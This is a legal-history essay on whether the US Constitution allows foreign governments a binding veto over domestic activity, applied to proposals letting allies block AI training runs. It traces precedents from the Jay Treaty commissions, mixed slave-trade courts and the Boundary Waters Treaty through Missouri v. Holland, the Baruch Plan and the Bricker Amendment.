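# Constitutional limits on giving foreign governments authority over activity inside the United States

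## The question and the constitutional rules it involves

The United States Constitution divides federal power among Congress, the President and the courts, and sets out how senior officials are appointed and how the country makes treaties. No clause covers a foreign government deciding what may happen on American soil, so lawyers and politicians have worked out the limits from those general rules, one dispute at a time, since the 1790s. The question has come back because some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence would let friendly governments stop a company from making a new AI model inside the United States.

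Making such a model takes a training run, a computation on many thousands of chips that often lasts weeks or months. Suppose a private company in Texas is ready to start a large one. US officials have looked at its plans and have no objection, but the British government refuses to allow it. An allied veto is a power, held by one or more friendly foreign governments, to stop a training run on US territory. No court has ruled on one, and the answer for the Texas company depends first on what kind of power the British government is using.

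### Four kinds of foreign say

Britain's role might be advisory. Britain tells Washington why it thinks the run is dangerous, and an American official reads the reasons and decides. The final US decision-maker is whoever has the legal power to accept or reject what outsiders say. Britain can be as insistent as it likes, as long as someone really holds that power.

A consent condition goes further. Congress could require a federal permit for every large training run and provide that the permit takes effect only if Britain agrees. U.S. officials would issue the permit and enforce the requirement, but a company in Texas could not lawfully start training until Britain agreed, even if those officials had approved the run.

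Britain's objection could also take the form of a decision that binds the United States under international law. For example, an agreement could set up a committee of allied governments, with each member promising to abide by its votes. If the committee voted against the Texas run, the United States would owe the other members a duty to prevent it. That duty would fall on the United States as a country, and whether it would also fall on the company is a separate question.

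A foreign government with direct power over the machines could stop them without any American acting. Engineers could build chips that work only while they hold an operating licence, a digital permission that someone has to keep renewing. If a British office controlled the renewals, it could stop computers in Texas by letting the licence lapse. No US official would have ordered the shutdown, so the company would have no American order to challenge.

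A real scheme might well combine these. An agreement could create the committee, a statute could make American permits depend on its vote, and licences in the chips could enforce the result. It still helps to analyse them separately, because a good legal defence of one often doesn't apply to another.

### Who may hold federal power

Article I of the Constitution vests "All legislative Powers herein granted" in "a Congress of the United States". The Supreme Court reads this as barring Congress from giving that power to others, a rule called the nondelegation doctrine. Congress cannot settle every detail itself, so it may leave officials some discretion in applying its laws if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, a phrase from a 1928 tariff case. The Court restated the test in *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025). Judges ask whether Congress has made clear the general policy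 the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority. They expect more guidance when the agency's action will affect the entire national economy than when the issue is narrow and technical.

This is an easy test to pass. Justia's constitutional annotation *Delegation of Legislative Power* describes the two laws that failed it, both in 1935. One let the President ban interstate shipments of oil produced above state quotas, with no guidance on when to do so. The other let him approve or write codes of "fair competition" for all of American industry. The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* still counted only those two. A statute telling the Commerce Department to halt any training run that would seriously help someone build a biological weapon would very probably pass this test.

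The intelligible-principle test is a problem for an allied veto because it concerns how much guidance Congress gives to a recipient presumed to belong to another branch of the American government. Courts apply a stricter rule, known as private nondelegation, to people outside government. They may make recommendations to a federal agency, but they may not hold the binding power. On this view, a carefully drafted standard would not save a law that gave the final decision to someone outside the government.

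Congress can make a foreign government's behavior matter without handing over any power by passing a rule that starts or stops when some event occurs. Justia cites *The Brig Aurora*, an 1813 case in which the Court upheld a law that revived restrictions on British shipping if the President proclaimed that France had stopped violating America's neutral trade. A defender of a consent condition can argue that Britain's refusal is another such event, and that Congress, which could ban the Texas run outright, can also ban it if Britain objects. A decent reply is that France had changed its own policy toward American ships, and the President certified the fact, whereas Britain would be passing judgment on one American company's conduct at home. Much of the argument over consent conditions is about whether a foreign government's refusal is an event that triggers Congress's rule or a judgment on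 conduct inside the United States.

Article II vests the "executive Power" in the President, who must "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed". The Supreme Court infers from these words that the President supervises the people who execute federal law and can generally dismiss them. In June 2026 it relied on that reasoning to strike down a statute protecting members of the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal without cause (DLA Piper, 2026).

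The same article contains the Appointments Clause, under which the President nominates ambassadors, judges and "all other Officers of the United States" and appoints them with the "Advice and Consent of the Senate". For "inferior Officers", whose work a more senior appointee directs, Congress may instead let the President alone, the courts or the heads of departments make the appointment. These are the only methods allowed, so Congress cannot give the choice to its own members. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down an arrangement that let them pick several of the commissioners who enforced federal election law.

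So who counts as an officer? The Congressional Research Service's *The Appointments Clause* (2026), a guide written for Congress, sets out a test with two parts:

- The person holds a continuing position established by law. A surgeon who examined pensioners only when the government called on him did not (1879). A judge with a career post inside the Securities and Exchange Commission did (2018).
- The person exercises significant authority under US law. The Supreme Court has put making rules, enforcing them and presiding over adversarial hearings in this category, without claiming that the list is complete.

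Someone who holds a continuing office created by statute and decides which companies may use their own data centers seems to meet both parts easily. If that person worked for the Commerce Department, the Clause would clearly apply.

### Agreements and their force at home

An allied veto would probably rest on an agreement with the allies, and American law provides several ways to make one. In *International Law and Agreements*, a survey also written for Congress, Mulligan (2023) sorts them by the source of the President's authority.

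An Article II treaty is made under the Treaty Clause, which empowers the President "to make Treaties, provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". A congressional-executive agreement needs ordinary legislation, which both houses can pass before or after the President signs the agreement. The United States joined the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. A sole executive agreement needs no vote because it rests on the President's own constitutional authority. The Supreme Court has accepted such agreements for settling claims with foreign nations. Other executive agreements fill in the details of an earlier treaty, such as the arrangements for a military base abroad.

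Executive agreements of all kinds make up more than 90 percent of the total, by the estimates Mulligan cites. No court has held that they can always replace treaties, and none has said which subjects require Senate approval. Presidents also make non-binding pledges, which can carry diplomatic weight but do not change existing legal powers. Such a pledge to consult Britain before approving large training runs would let Britain give its views but not block an approval.

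Suppose now that the Senate has approved a treaty in which the United States promises to honor the allied committee's votes. Someone who took the committee's vote to a court in Texas usually could not get an order stopping the run, although the Supremacy Clause, read alone, suggests otherwise. That clause, in Article VI, lists "all Treaties made, or which shall be made" under American authority as part of "the supreme Law of the Land".

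A treaty can create a duty between countries without creating a rule for judges to apply. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court considered a ruling by the International Court of Justice, the main judicial body of the United Nations, that 51 Mexican prisoners were entitled to a fresh review of their convictions. The justices accepted that international law required the United States to comply, but they held that the ruling did not bind the Texas courts. The Court defined a self-executing treaty as one that has "automatic domestic effect as federal law upon ratification", and it found that the treaties behind the prisoners' claim did not have that effect. When a treaty is not self-executing, the President cannot turn it into domestic law alone, so Congress has to pass a statute.

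Some promises probably need a statute however the negotiators word them. According to Mulligan, lower courts have said that a treaty cannot by itself spend federal money, and have suggested that it cannot create crimes either. An allied veto backed by prison terms for executives who defied it would therefore have to go through both houses of Congress. The United States would still be bound internationally from the day the agreement took effect. If Congress never acted, Britain could fairly accuse the United States of violating the agreement, even though the Texas company would not have broken any law.

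Congress can override even a self-executing treaty in domestic law by passing a later statute. The classic case is *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888). New York merchants had paid duties on sugar from the Dominican Republic, although a treaty promised that Dominican goods would face no higher duties than similar goods from any other country, and Hawaiian sugar was entering free. Justice Stephen Field, writing for the Supreme Court, thought that the treaty did not forbid a special bargain with Hawaii. He added that the merchants would lose anyway, because Congress had passed the law imposing the duties after the treaty was made. The Constitution puts treaties and statutes on the same footing, so where the two conflict, "the one last in date will control the other". A later self-executing treaty likewise displaces an earlier statute.

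The Dominican government could complain to the President, but American courts could not give it redress. Britain would be in the same position if the Senate approved an allied veto in 2027 and Congress passed a law in 2029 letting the Texas run proceed. American judges would apply the 2029 law, and the veto would no longer have force in US courts. The United States might be in breach of the treaty, and Britain could protest or retaliate.

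A sole executive agreement is even weaker. Courts have refused to let one override a conflicting statute on matters the Constitution expressly assigns to Congress. Every agreement, whatever its form, ranks below the Constitution.

An operating licence is harder for Congress to undo than a consent condition. If Congress repeals a consent condition, the company no longer needs British approval. But repeal does not renew a licence, so if an office in London still issues the renewals, the chips in Texas stay off until that office renews the licence or an engineer bypasses the lock. A later Congress's power to change its mind makes many international commitments easier to accept, but it would be much less useful here.

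### The central difficulty

The British government appointed the official who turns down the Texas company. The President did not nominate this official, and the Senate did not confirm the appointment. The President cannot order the official to reconsider or dismiss the official for a bad decision. Yet the decision determines what an American company may do in its own building with its own machines.

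*The Test for Determining “Officer” Status Under the Appointments Clause* (2025) limits the Clause to positions that are part of the federal government. It is an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), whose advice guides the executive branch but does not bind courts. A position is generally part of the federal government if the government created the body in question and controls it. The federal government neither created nor controls a British ministry, so on this reading the Clause does not cover one. When someone outside the government exercises federal authority, OLC asks whether Congress has made an unlawful delegation.

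Oddly, this means that the less control Washington has over the person deciding, the less the Appointments Clause applies. OLC has worried about evasion. In a 2007 opinion quoted by the Congressional Research Service, it denied that Congress could escape the Clause by hiring a contractor to supervise the Justice Department. The delegation rule doesn't fit neatly either, because the 2025 opinion describes it as a limit on giving federal authority to a private entity, and a foreign government is not private. It has public responsibilities, and the Constitution provides for the President to make treaties with foreign governments. This arguably makes Britain a more acceptable holder of the power than a trade association, but Britain is also arguably a worse one because a trade association is at least subject to American law.

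Agreements with other countries always limit a government's freedom of action, and nobody thinks the Constitution forbids them for that reason. If the United States can promise to give up a class of weapons, it can presumably promise that no one on its territory will train a certain class of model. An allied veto is harder to defend because it leaves decisions to be made later, case by case, by someone no American chose. Governments have made agreements that leave decisions open in this way before, on matters including import duties and chemical weapons inspections. The earliest under the Constitution was the Jay Treaty of 1794, which sent disputes between Britain and the United States to commissions on which both countries had members.

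## Foreign courts and joint commissions on American territory, 1794 to 1914

In February 1794, Chief Justice John Jay announced a Supreme Court decision about French officials who were holding courts in American ports. The Court held that a foreign government had no right to do this unless a treaty allowed it. Nine months later, while still Chief Justice, he signed the Jay Treaty, which he had negotiated with Britain. Under it, commissioners appointed by Britain soon came to Philadelphia.

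### French prize courts

France was at war with Britain in 1794, and the United States was neutral. French privateers, private ships with a government licence to attack enemy trade, brought captured ships into American ports. A captain could not safely sell a captured ship until a court declared it lawful prize, and French consuls had begun to hold their own prize courts in the United States.

One capture led to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *The Betsey* (1794), usually cited as *Glass v. The Sloop Betsey*. A privateer took the sloop on the high seas and sent it to Baltimore. Swedes owned the ship, and Swedes and Americans owned the cargo, so all the owners were from neutral countries. They asked the federal district court in Maryland to return their property. The privateer's French captain replied that only French courts could judge a French capture, and that a Franco-American treaty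 barred American officials from examining French prizes. The owners' lawyers answered that the treaty covered only ships taken from France's enemies. The lower courts sided with the captain.

The justices reversed, holding that the district court could hear the owners' claim. That settled the appeal, but they had told the lawyers that they also meant to decide a question neither side had raised, whether a foreign nation could set up a prize court in the United States without a treaty. One of the captain's lawyers said that the French minister had given no instructions to argue it, and Jay immediately delivered a unanimous opinion. The Court declared that "no foreign power can, of right, institute or erect any court of judicature" within American jurisdiction unless a treaty warrants it, and no treaty authorized the French consuls to hold one.

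This statement is part of the Court's formal judgment, so it counts for more than a passing remark. Still, the justices made it without hearing any argument, and the owners would have won their hearing without it. The Court said that a foreign court could not operate on American soil without a treaty, but it did not say that a treaty would always be enough, and it had no treaty of the relevant kind before it. A defender of an allied veto would want to quote this exception for treaties, but could easily read too much into it.

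The opinion in *The Betsey* also concerned courts sitting inside the United States. It does not settle whether the rule covers a British office that would shut down machines in Texas by deciding in London to let chip licences lapse.

### The Jay Treaty commissions

The treaty of November 1794 set up three commissions. One had to settle a disputed stretch of the northeastern boundary. Another sat in Philadelphia and heard claims from British merchants who could not collect debts from Americans. A third sat in London and heard claims mainly from American shipowners whose vessels or cargoes the British had seized.

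Each government named two members of each claims commission, and the Senate confirmed the American ones. Those four tried to agree on a fifth. If they failed, each side proposed a name and they drew lots. The draw produced a British majority in Philadelphia and an American majority in London. The boundary commission had three members, chosen in much the same way.

According to Jenny Martinez's *International Courts and the U.S. Constitution* (2011), opponents of the treaty argued that this was unconstitutional because the commissioners would be doing the work of federal judges without the appointment and protections that Article III of the Constitution requires. The Senate heard the objection and approved the treaty anyway. That vote is good evidence of what most senators of the founding generation would accept, but it is political practice that no court endorsed.

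The boundary commissioners reached a unanimous decision, and the London commission made more than 500 awards, worth over $11 million, to American claimants. But the Philadelphia commission collapsed after its members quarrelled, and the two governments settled the merchants' claims by diplomacy.

These bodies bound the governments. If the Philadelphia commission found for a British merchant, the United States owed the money. The commissioners did not order the American debtor to pay, and they had no power to order any American to stop doing something. The Jay Treaty is therefore a solid precedent for letting a body with foreign members decide what the United States owes another country, but a much weaker one for letting such a body decide what a company in the United States may do.

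### Mixed courts for the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807 and then began trying to stop other countries' trade. In 1817 and 1818 it made treaties with Spain, Portugal and the Netherlands that let each side's warships search the other's merchant ships and bring suspected slavers before a mixed court, to which each government appointed a judge. When the two judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose an arbitrator from one of the two countries, who cast the deciding vote. The courts could free the people on board and have the ship sold, but they could not punish the crew. By Martinez's count, they heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people.

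Britain invited the United States to join the courts in 1818. President James Monroe's cabinet discussed the offer that October, and Secretary of State John Quincy Adams recorded the argument in his diary. Attorney General William Wirt said that the government had no power to establish a court that included foreigners, sat outside the country and had judges Congress could not impeach. Adams disagreed. He compared the courts to the joint commissions under earlier treaties and saw "no constitutional difficulty in the way". Wirt replied that courts applying the law of nations, as international law was then called, were different from courts enforcing America's own "municipal and penal statutes".

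Adams later used the objection he had rejected. Over the next few years he told British diplomats that the Constitution did not allow judges who were beyond impeachment, and that the Fifth Amendment forbade bringing American citizens before such a court. In a letter of December 1820 he complained that Americans would have to answer penal charges without a grand jury or a trial jury. The American side also objected that the Supreme Court could not review the court's decisions. In 1824 the two countries signed a treaty that instead sent each captured ship to the courts of its own country, but the Senate amended it in ways that Britain would not accept.

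The United States agreed to mixed slave-trade courts with Britain during the Civil War, when Abraham Lincoln's government was anxious to keep Britain from helping the Confederacy. The 1862 *Treaty between United States and Great Britain* created three of these courts, in Sierra Leone, at the Cape of Good Hope and in New York. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Mixed Slave-Trade Courts, 1862-1870*.

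A British cruiser might stop an American merchant ship off Cuba and find shackles and far more drinking water than the crew could need. Under the treaty, either discovery would count as proof of slaving unless the owner could explain it. The ship would go to the court in New York, where an American judge and a British judge would examine its papers and question its master. If they disagreed and the British arbitrator was chosen by lot, the two British appointees could outvote the American, condemn the ship and have it broken up for sale. The treaty allowed no appeal, so the owner could not take the case to the Supreme Court.

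On paper, then, the Senate accepted a tribunal on American soil in which foreigners could make the final decision about an American's property. But the treaty kept that power narrow. Warships could search only near the African coast and around Cuba, and never in the other country's territorial waters. Crews would be sent home for punishment under their own country's laws. The court would sit in New York but judge conduct at sea. The slave trade dwindled so fast that the judges, who were paid until 1870, never heard a case.

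### Kontorovich and Martinez

In *The constitutionality of international courts* (2009), Eugene Kontorovich considered whether the United States could join the International Criminal Court, a permanent court that tries individuals for crimes such as genocide. He took as the important precedent the country's refusal to join the mixed courts, which lasted forty-five years under eleven presidents. He argued that leading figures of the early republic unanimously believed the Constitution forbade an international criminal court with power over Americans. He saw far less difficulty with noncriminal tribunals, and used that distinction to explain why the same generation had accepted the Jay Treaty commissions.

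Martinez wrote her article as a reply. The diary supports her on unanimity, since Adams at first disagreed with Wirt. She also argues that the government's real objection was to searches. British officers had boarded American ships for years to seize sailors for their navy, and the two countries had fought a war partly over this practice. In 1819 Adams told the British minister privately that this was the difficulty and that he did not want to revive the dispute in official letters, so a constitutional objection was an easier way to refuse.

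The 1824 treaty accepted searches and left out the mixed courts, which is the opposite of what one would expect if, as Martinez argues, searches were the real problem. She admits that this is probably the best evidence that the constitutional objections were sincere. She argues that searches were tolerable because American courts could award damages against British officers who abused the power to search. That is plausible, but it also suggests that the Americans cared a good deal about who would be judging.

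Martinez has much the stronger argument that the mixed courts were not criminal courts. Kontorovich reasoned that condemning a ship punishes its owner, but the Supreme Court had held in 1796 that a forfeiture case against a ship was civil and needed no jury, and it applied the same rule to a slave-trade case in 1805. An American vessel captured the *Antelope* in 1820 with more than 280 captives aboard. A jury acquitted the *Antelope*'s captain of piracy in a criminal trial, while in a civil case a judge sitting without a jury decided who should get the ship and the captives. Adams and Wirt both worked on that litigation, so they almost certainly understood the difference. Still, Adams's letter about grand juries shows that he sometimes wrote as if Americans would face criminal trials.

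In the 1820s most judges thought that the law of nations still permitted the slave trade, so a mixed court trying an American ship would have been enforcing an American ban. Adams repeatedly objected to foreigners trying Americans for offences against their own country's laws. Martinez's central claim is that this objection no longer applied by 1862, because so many countries had outlawed the trade by treaty that the courts would be applying international law.

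This fits Wirt's words in 1818 very well but is less convincing as an account of 1862. The Senate voted in the middle of a war, with a strong reason to please Britain, and senators who kept quiet about the Constitution may have been thinking about other things. Charles Sumner had considered the constitutional question, because he told the Senate that the old objections were "wholly superficial and untenable". Neither episode is a strong precedent, because officials made the objections mostly in private meetings and diplomatic letters, and no case ever tested whether the 1862 courts were constitutional.

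Kontorovich is generally stricter than Martinez about international courts, but his reading could allow an allied committee to stop an AI training run if it punished no one. Martinez's reading is less favorable to the committee because no general rule of international law forbids training a large AI model. The ban would come from an American statute or an agreement among a few allies. She writes that it would be "constitutionally alarming" if Congress could hand purely domestic criminal law to an international court by signing a bilateral treaty, and she gives the example of a terrorism court set up by agreement with Palau. On her view, a ban that most countries had joined would be much easier to justify than one between only the United States and Britain.

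### The International Prize Court

The complaint about appeals arose again in 1907, when a conference at The Hague agreed to create an International Prize Court. Countries at war would keep their own prize courts, but in certain cases the losing side could appeal to the new one. A case about an American capture might therefore go from the Supreme Court to judges in the Netherlands, who could overrule the Supreme Court's decision.

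American delegates raised the problem at a naval conference in London soon afterwards. According to the British government's written answer to a member of Parliament, printed in Hansard (1909), the delegates held that the Constitution ruled out appeals from American prize courts or the Supreme Court to an international court. They proposed instead that the losing party could start a fresh case at the international court, which could award compensation if it agreed with the claim.

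Other governments accepted the idea, and the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Additional Protocol to the Convention* (1910) sets out the result. A country with constitutional difficulties could declare that anyone challenging its captures must sue for damages. In such a suit, the court could not rule on whether the capture was valid, or reverse or affirm the national court's decision. If it thought the capture illegal, it set the damages.

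If the US Navy had seized a Norwegian ship in wartime and the Supreme Court had upheld the capture, the international court could have overturned that judgment under the original plan. Under the protocol, the judgment would have stood and the United States would have kept the ship, but the Treasury might have had to pay the Norwegian owner for it. The Senate consented to this version in February 1911, but the court never came into being.

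The protocol's method would carry over to AI. Allies could agree that a committee may award compensation for harm from a training run that the United States had allowed, while leaving the American decision in force. But a right to damages can't stop a run before it does harm, which is the purpose of an allied veto. It is also unclear how much the original objection matters for a veto. The delegates were protecting the finality of American court judgments, whereas a British veto would normally override a permit from an executive agency. Many American laws let someone other than a judge override such a permit.

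### The Boundary Waters Treaty

Unlike these bodies, the International Joint Commission had the power to decide in advance what a private company could build. The United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign relations, created the commission through the Boundary Waters Treaty of January 1909. The Senate consented to the treaty that March.

The treaty defines boundary waters as the lakes and rivers along which the border runs, from shore to shore. Anyone who wants to use, obstruct or divert these waters in a new way that affects the natural level or flow on the other side of the border needs permission from both the commission and the government on whose side the work will be done. This applies to private companies as well as public bodies.

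A related article covers dams further inland, both on rivers that flow out of boundary waters and downstream of the border on rivers that cross it, if they would raise the water level on the other side of the border. An American company building a dam well inside Washington State could therefore need the commission's approval if its reservoir would back up into British Columbia.

Ordinary household and sanitary uses are exempt, as are uses that already existed. Each government may also deepen channels and improve harbours on its own side without approval, as long as the work does not materially change the water level or flow across the border. The two governments can settle a particular project by special agreement instead of sending it to the commission.

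The President appoints three commissioners, and the British Crown originally appointed the other three on Canada's recommendation. Under the rules they apply, the two countries have equal rights to use the boundary waters, each on its own side. Where uses conflict, household and sanitary needs come before navigation, which comes before power and irrigation. The commissioners may attach conditions to an approval. If a project will raise the water on the far side of the border, they must require the builder to protect or compensate the people it may injure.

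The commission decides by majority. Each country appoints three of its members, so a decision takes at least four votes, and neither side can approve or reject anything without persuading at least one commissioner from the other. If the vote on an application is tied, each group of commissioners reports to its own government, and the two governments try to reach an agreement, which the commission then carries out. The Jay Treaty and the slave-trade treaty used a lottery to break ties instead.

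If the governments can't agree, the treaty provides no further procedure, and the project still lacks the approval it needs. Three Canadian commissioners voting together can block an American company's project for as long as Ottawa supports them, even if the company has every permission Washington can give. This power is very close to a consent condition, and it has been part of American law for more than a century. American commissioners hold the same power over Canadian companies.

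Either government can also ask the commission to investigate a question along the border, but its report is only advisory. The governments can submit almost any dispute to it for a binding decision, with an umpire if the commissioners split. The United States needs the Senate's consent for each such submission. The commission's standing power to make binding decisions therefore covers only a defined class of water projects.

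### The power company at Sault Ste. Marie

The commission soon had to apply these rules to a private American business. Lake Superior empties into Lake Huron through the St. Marys River, which drops over rapids between Sault Ste. Marie, Michigan, and Sault Ste. Marie, Ontario. The Michigan Northern Power Company drew water through a canal on the American side to generate electricity. The more water the power companies diverted around the rapids, the more they affected the level of Lake Superior, where both countries had ports.

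Senators had worried about the rapids when they approved the treaty, and they added an understanding that it would not change the existing rights of landowners there. The company nonetheless applied to the commission for approval of its works and use of the water.

The commission approved them, with conditions, in an order of May 1914. The gates in the river and the canals had to operate so as to keep Lake Superior, as nearly as possible, between 602.1 and 603.6 feet above mean tide at New York, without harming navigation or causing unduly high water below the rapids. The order put the gates, including the headgates of the power canals, under the direct control of a board with one American and one Canadian member, and required the board to write the operating rules. The commission issued a matching order to a Canadian steel company on the opposite bank.

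So a Canadian official shared control over how much water an American company in Michigan could run through its own canal. Because this control continued after the initial approval, the arrangement is more like ongoing supervision of a data center than like a building permit.

The company was in a weak position to complain, though. In *United States v. Chandler-Dunbar Water Power Co.* (1913), a case about the same rapids, the Supreme Court held that owning the riverbank gave a company no property right in the river's flow that it could assert against the federal government. The government could therefore refuse to allow any use of water power at the Sault. A company that wants to use chips it has bought in its own building has a stronger property claim.

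The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the Constitution allows the commission's power over private projects, and no court has struck it down. Lawsuits have tended to come from people with flooded land. New York State sued the commission in 2019, but for damages after high water on Lake Ontario. An executive order has also given the commission immunity as an international organisation since 1948, which makes a direct challenge harder. American courts give some weight to long practice that Congress and successive presidents have accepted, so the commission's record helps the case for an allied veto, though less than a judgment upholding its power would.

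### How far the treaty reaches

The Boundary Waters Treaty is the strongest early precedent for giving a foreign government a say over private business inside the United States. It is a much weaker precedent for giving one a say over purely domestic activity, because its drafters deliberately excluded most of it.

Lake Michigan is the clearest example. The treaty's definition of boundary waters excludes it because it lies wholly inside the United States, although it joins Lake Huron and taking water from it lowers both lakes. Canada got a right to navigate Lake Michigan but no vote on how much water Americans take from it. Similarly, each country keeps exclusive control over the use and diversion of river water on its own side that would naturally flow across the border or into boundary waters. These diversions don't need the commission's approval, and a person they injure in the other country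 has to sue, with the same legal remedy as a local resident.

Supporters of an allied veto can fairly answer that some dangerous AI models are more like a dam on the border than a canal in Illinois, because a model trained in Texas could help a terrorist in Birmingham. But an engineer can calculate how far a dam will raise the water on the Ontario shore, and if it won't raise it at all, the commission has no say. A training run's effect abroad usually has to be forecast from what strangers may do with the finished model, and most runs will have no harmful effect there. A joint commission for AI would be closest to the 1909 model if it dealt only with runs that met a stated test of danger to the other country. A British right to refuse any large run in Texas, whatever its purpose, would be more like giving Canada a vote on Lake Michigan, which lies entirely inside the United States.

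The 1909 treaty does not settle whether the Constitution required these limits or the negotiators simply preferred them. The Supreme Court came closer to addressing that question in *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), a case about birds that migrated across the same border.

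## The reach of the treaty power, 1920 to 1958

### Missouri v. Holland

Congress passed a law in 1913 to protect ducks, geese and other birds that migrate across state lines and the Canadian border. Federal judges in Arkansas and Kansas soon held it unconstitutional. The Constitution lists the subjects on which Congress may legislate, and the Tenth Amendment leaves everything else to the states or the people. The judges thought the power to regulate hunting belonged to the states.

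In 1916 the government instead made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, in which each country promised to protect the birds through its own laws. Congress passed the Migratory Bird Treaty Act in 1918 to carry out the treaty. Missouri sued Ray Holland, a federal game warden, to stop him from enforcing the Act. The state argued that a treaty could not give Congress a power that the Constitution had left to the states.

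In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), seven of the nine justices rejected that argument. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes noted that the Constitution gives the treaty power to the federal government and forbids the states to make treaties. Congress may pass laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out federal powers, so if the bird treaty was valid, the Act was valid too, even if Congress could not have passed it without the treaty. Holmes found no "prohibitory words" in the Constitution against the treaty, and he would not infer a ban from "some invisible radiation" of the Tenth Amendment. The birds spent only part of the year in Missouri, and protecting them required action by both countries.

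One of Holmes's remarks worried people for decades. Under the Supremacy Clause, statutes are supreme law when they follow the Constitution, but treaties are supreme when they are made "under the authority of the United States". Holmes wondered whether that authority meant anything more than completing the formal steps of treaty-making. If it didn't, the President and the Senate could override the Constitution by treaty. He immediately added that he was not denying all limits on the treaty power, and the outcome of the case did not depend on the remark.

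*Holland* is about how much power the federal government has compared with the states, and has very little to do with who may exercise that power. Congress wrote the bird law, and an American warden enforced it. Britain could complain if the United States let hunters shoot too many ducks, but it had no say over whether a particular Missourian could shoot one. The case therefore doesn't show that a treaty can transfer a decision from an American official to a British one.

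An allied veto would hardly depend on the power that *Holland* supplies. Since the late 1930s the Supreme Court has read Congress's power over interstate commerce much more broadly than those judges in Arkansas and Kansas did, and it would very probably let Congress regulate large commercial training runs without any treaty. The Court avoided reconsidering *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014), but the Texas company would gain little even if the Court later overruled *Holland*.

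Holmes also did not need to decide whether a treaty may regulate something that stays inside one country, because the birds in *Holland* crossed national borders. After the decision, it was still unclear whether the Constitution required the limits in the 1909 boundary treaty or whether they were a choice.

### The warning in Geofroy v. Riggs

Justice Field had described the limits of the treaty power thirty years earlier, in *Geofroy v. Riggs* (1890). The Court held that a treaty with France let French citizens inherit land in Washington, D.C. Field also explained that a treaty may deal with any proper subject of negotiation with another country, but may not "authorize what the Constitution forbids", change "the character of the government" or that of a state, or give away a state's territory without its consent.

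Nobody had claimed that the French treaty did any of these things, so the warning did not bind later courts. The Supreme Court has never struck down a treaty for changing the character of the government, and it is unclear what that phrase covers. Giving the British Parliament a vote on American statutes would surely qualify. A veto over one kind of computing is much smaller, and few people would say that the American form of government changed when Canadian commissioners gained a comparable power over dams. Still, a veto over AI would matter more as a larger share of American industry and defence came to depend on AI. Critics of an allied veto can quote Field's phrase, but a judge could not apply it with much confidence.

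### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after the first atomic bomb, the United States itself proposed giving an international body far more power over American companies than an allied veto would. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented the plan, which was based on a report for the State Department usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The report had concluded that simply outlawing the bomb would put too much pressure on governments' good faith, and that relying on constant international inspection would be impractical and offensive. It favored putting the dangerous kinds of atomic activity in international hands.

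The Baruch Plan would have created an international agency to own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, and to control, inspect and license all other atomic activities. An American company that wanted to run even a small research reactor might have needed the agency's permission. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, so the Senate never voted on it and no court examined it.

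President Harry Truman's government presumably believed it could lawfully keep the bargain it was offering, perhaps with new statutes. That is weak evidence of what the Constitution allows, because governments often put off such legal problems until the other side has agreed.

Seven years later, Attorney General Herbert Brownell (1953) testified against a proposed constitutional amendment. He told senators that the plan's international inspections "clearly would conflict" with the amendment, and treated this as a reason to reject it. His argument makes sense only if the Constitution already allowed the inspections, which he assumed without argument. He did not discuss whether the agency's staff would have had to be officers of the United States.

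### What the Bricker drafts would have banned

Senator John Bricker, an Ohio Republican, proposed the amendment. He and his allies in the American Bar Association feared that the new United Nations would write treaties on subjects such as human rights and labour that would become law inside the United States. *Holland* added to their fear because it let a treaty expand Congress's powers.

Wikisource's *Bricker Amendment* (1952) collects the amendment's drafts, two of which dealt directly with foreign control. The first, from February 1952, would have barred any treaty or executive agreement from handing a foreign government or an international body any of the "legislative, executive, or judicial powers" that the Constitution gives to Congress, the President and the courts.

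Bricker reworded the ban in January 1953. Under the new wording, a treaty could not let a foreign government or an international body "supervise, control, or adjudicate" the constitutional rights of Americans inside their own country, or anything else that was "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of the United States. Another section applied the same limits to executive agreements.

The 1953 wording was broader than the 1952 wording. Under it, a British veto over the Texas company would almost certainly have counted as control by a foreign power, and the remaining dispute would have been whether AI training is an essentially domestic matter. Under the 1952 wording, Britain could have claimed that it was only giving or withholding its own consent, not exercising a power that belonged to the President.

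Brownell listed agreements that the 1953 clause might undo. The clause would have cast doubt on claims commissions such as the one the United States and Mexico created in 1868, which awarded American citizens more than $4 million. It could have invalidated the 1909 boundary treaty, because its joint commission had "ultimate approving power" over some uses of water. An early treaty had let French consuls in the United States judge disputes between French subjects.

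His example of a drug-control protocol is closer to some proposals for AI. The protocol let the World Health Organization add newly discovered addictive drugs to a list, and member countries then had to limit the drugs' manufacture and distribution. An allied committee could similarly list dangerous kinds of training run and leave each government to enforce the list. But the health organization only classified substances, while an allied veto would be closer to deciding whether a particular American company could open its factory.

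### The votes of 1954

The full Senate never voted on the foreign-control clause. The Judiciary Committee left it out of the text it reported in June 1953, two months after Brownell's testimony. The committee's version provided instead that a treaty could become internal law "only through legislation which would be valid in the absence of treaty". This would have reversed *Holland*. None of the later drafts that Wikisource reproduces, the last from 1957, restores the ban on foreign control.

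President Dwight Eisenhower opposed the amendment because he thought it would cripple the President's conduct of foreign policy. Lyndon Johnson, who led the Senate Democrats, helped him by persuading Senator Walter George of Georgia to offer a milder text. Under George's version, a treaty that conflicted with the Constitution would have had no force, and international agreements other than treaties would have needed an act of Congress to become domestic law.

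In February 1954 the Senate rejected Bricker's version by 50 votes to 42. Senators then voted 61 to 30 to replace it with George's text, but the final vote was 60 to 31. The amendment needed two thirds of those voting and, as the Council on Foreign Relations recalls, fell one vote short. Had it passed, the House and three quarters of the states would still have had to approve it.

The Senate left the Constitution unchanged, but its votes do not show whether senators thought the Constitution allowed or already prohibited treaties that gave foreign governments power over domestic matters. The texts before the Senate did not include a ban on such treaties, and much of the fight by then was about executive agreements and the President's freedom of action.

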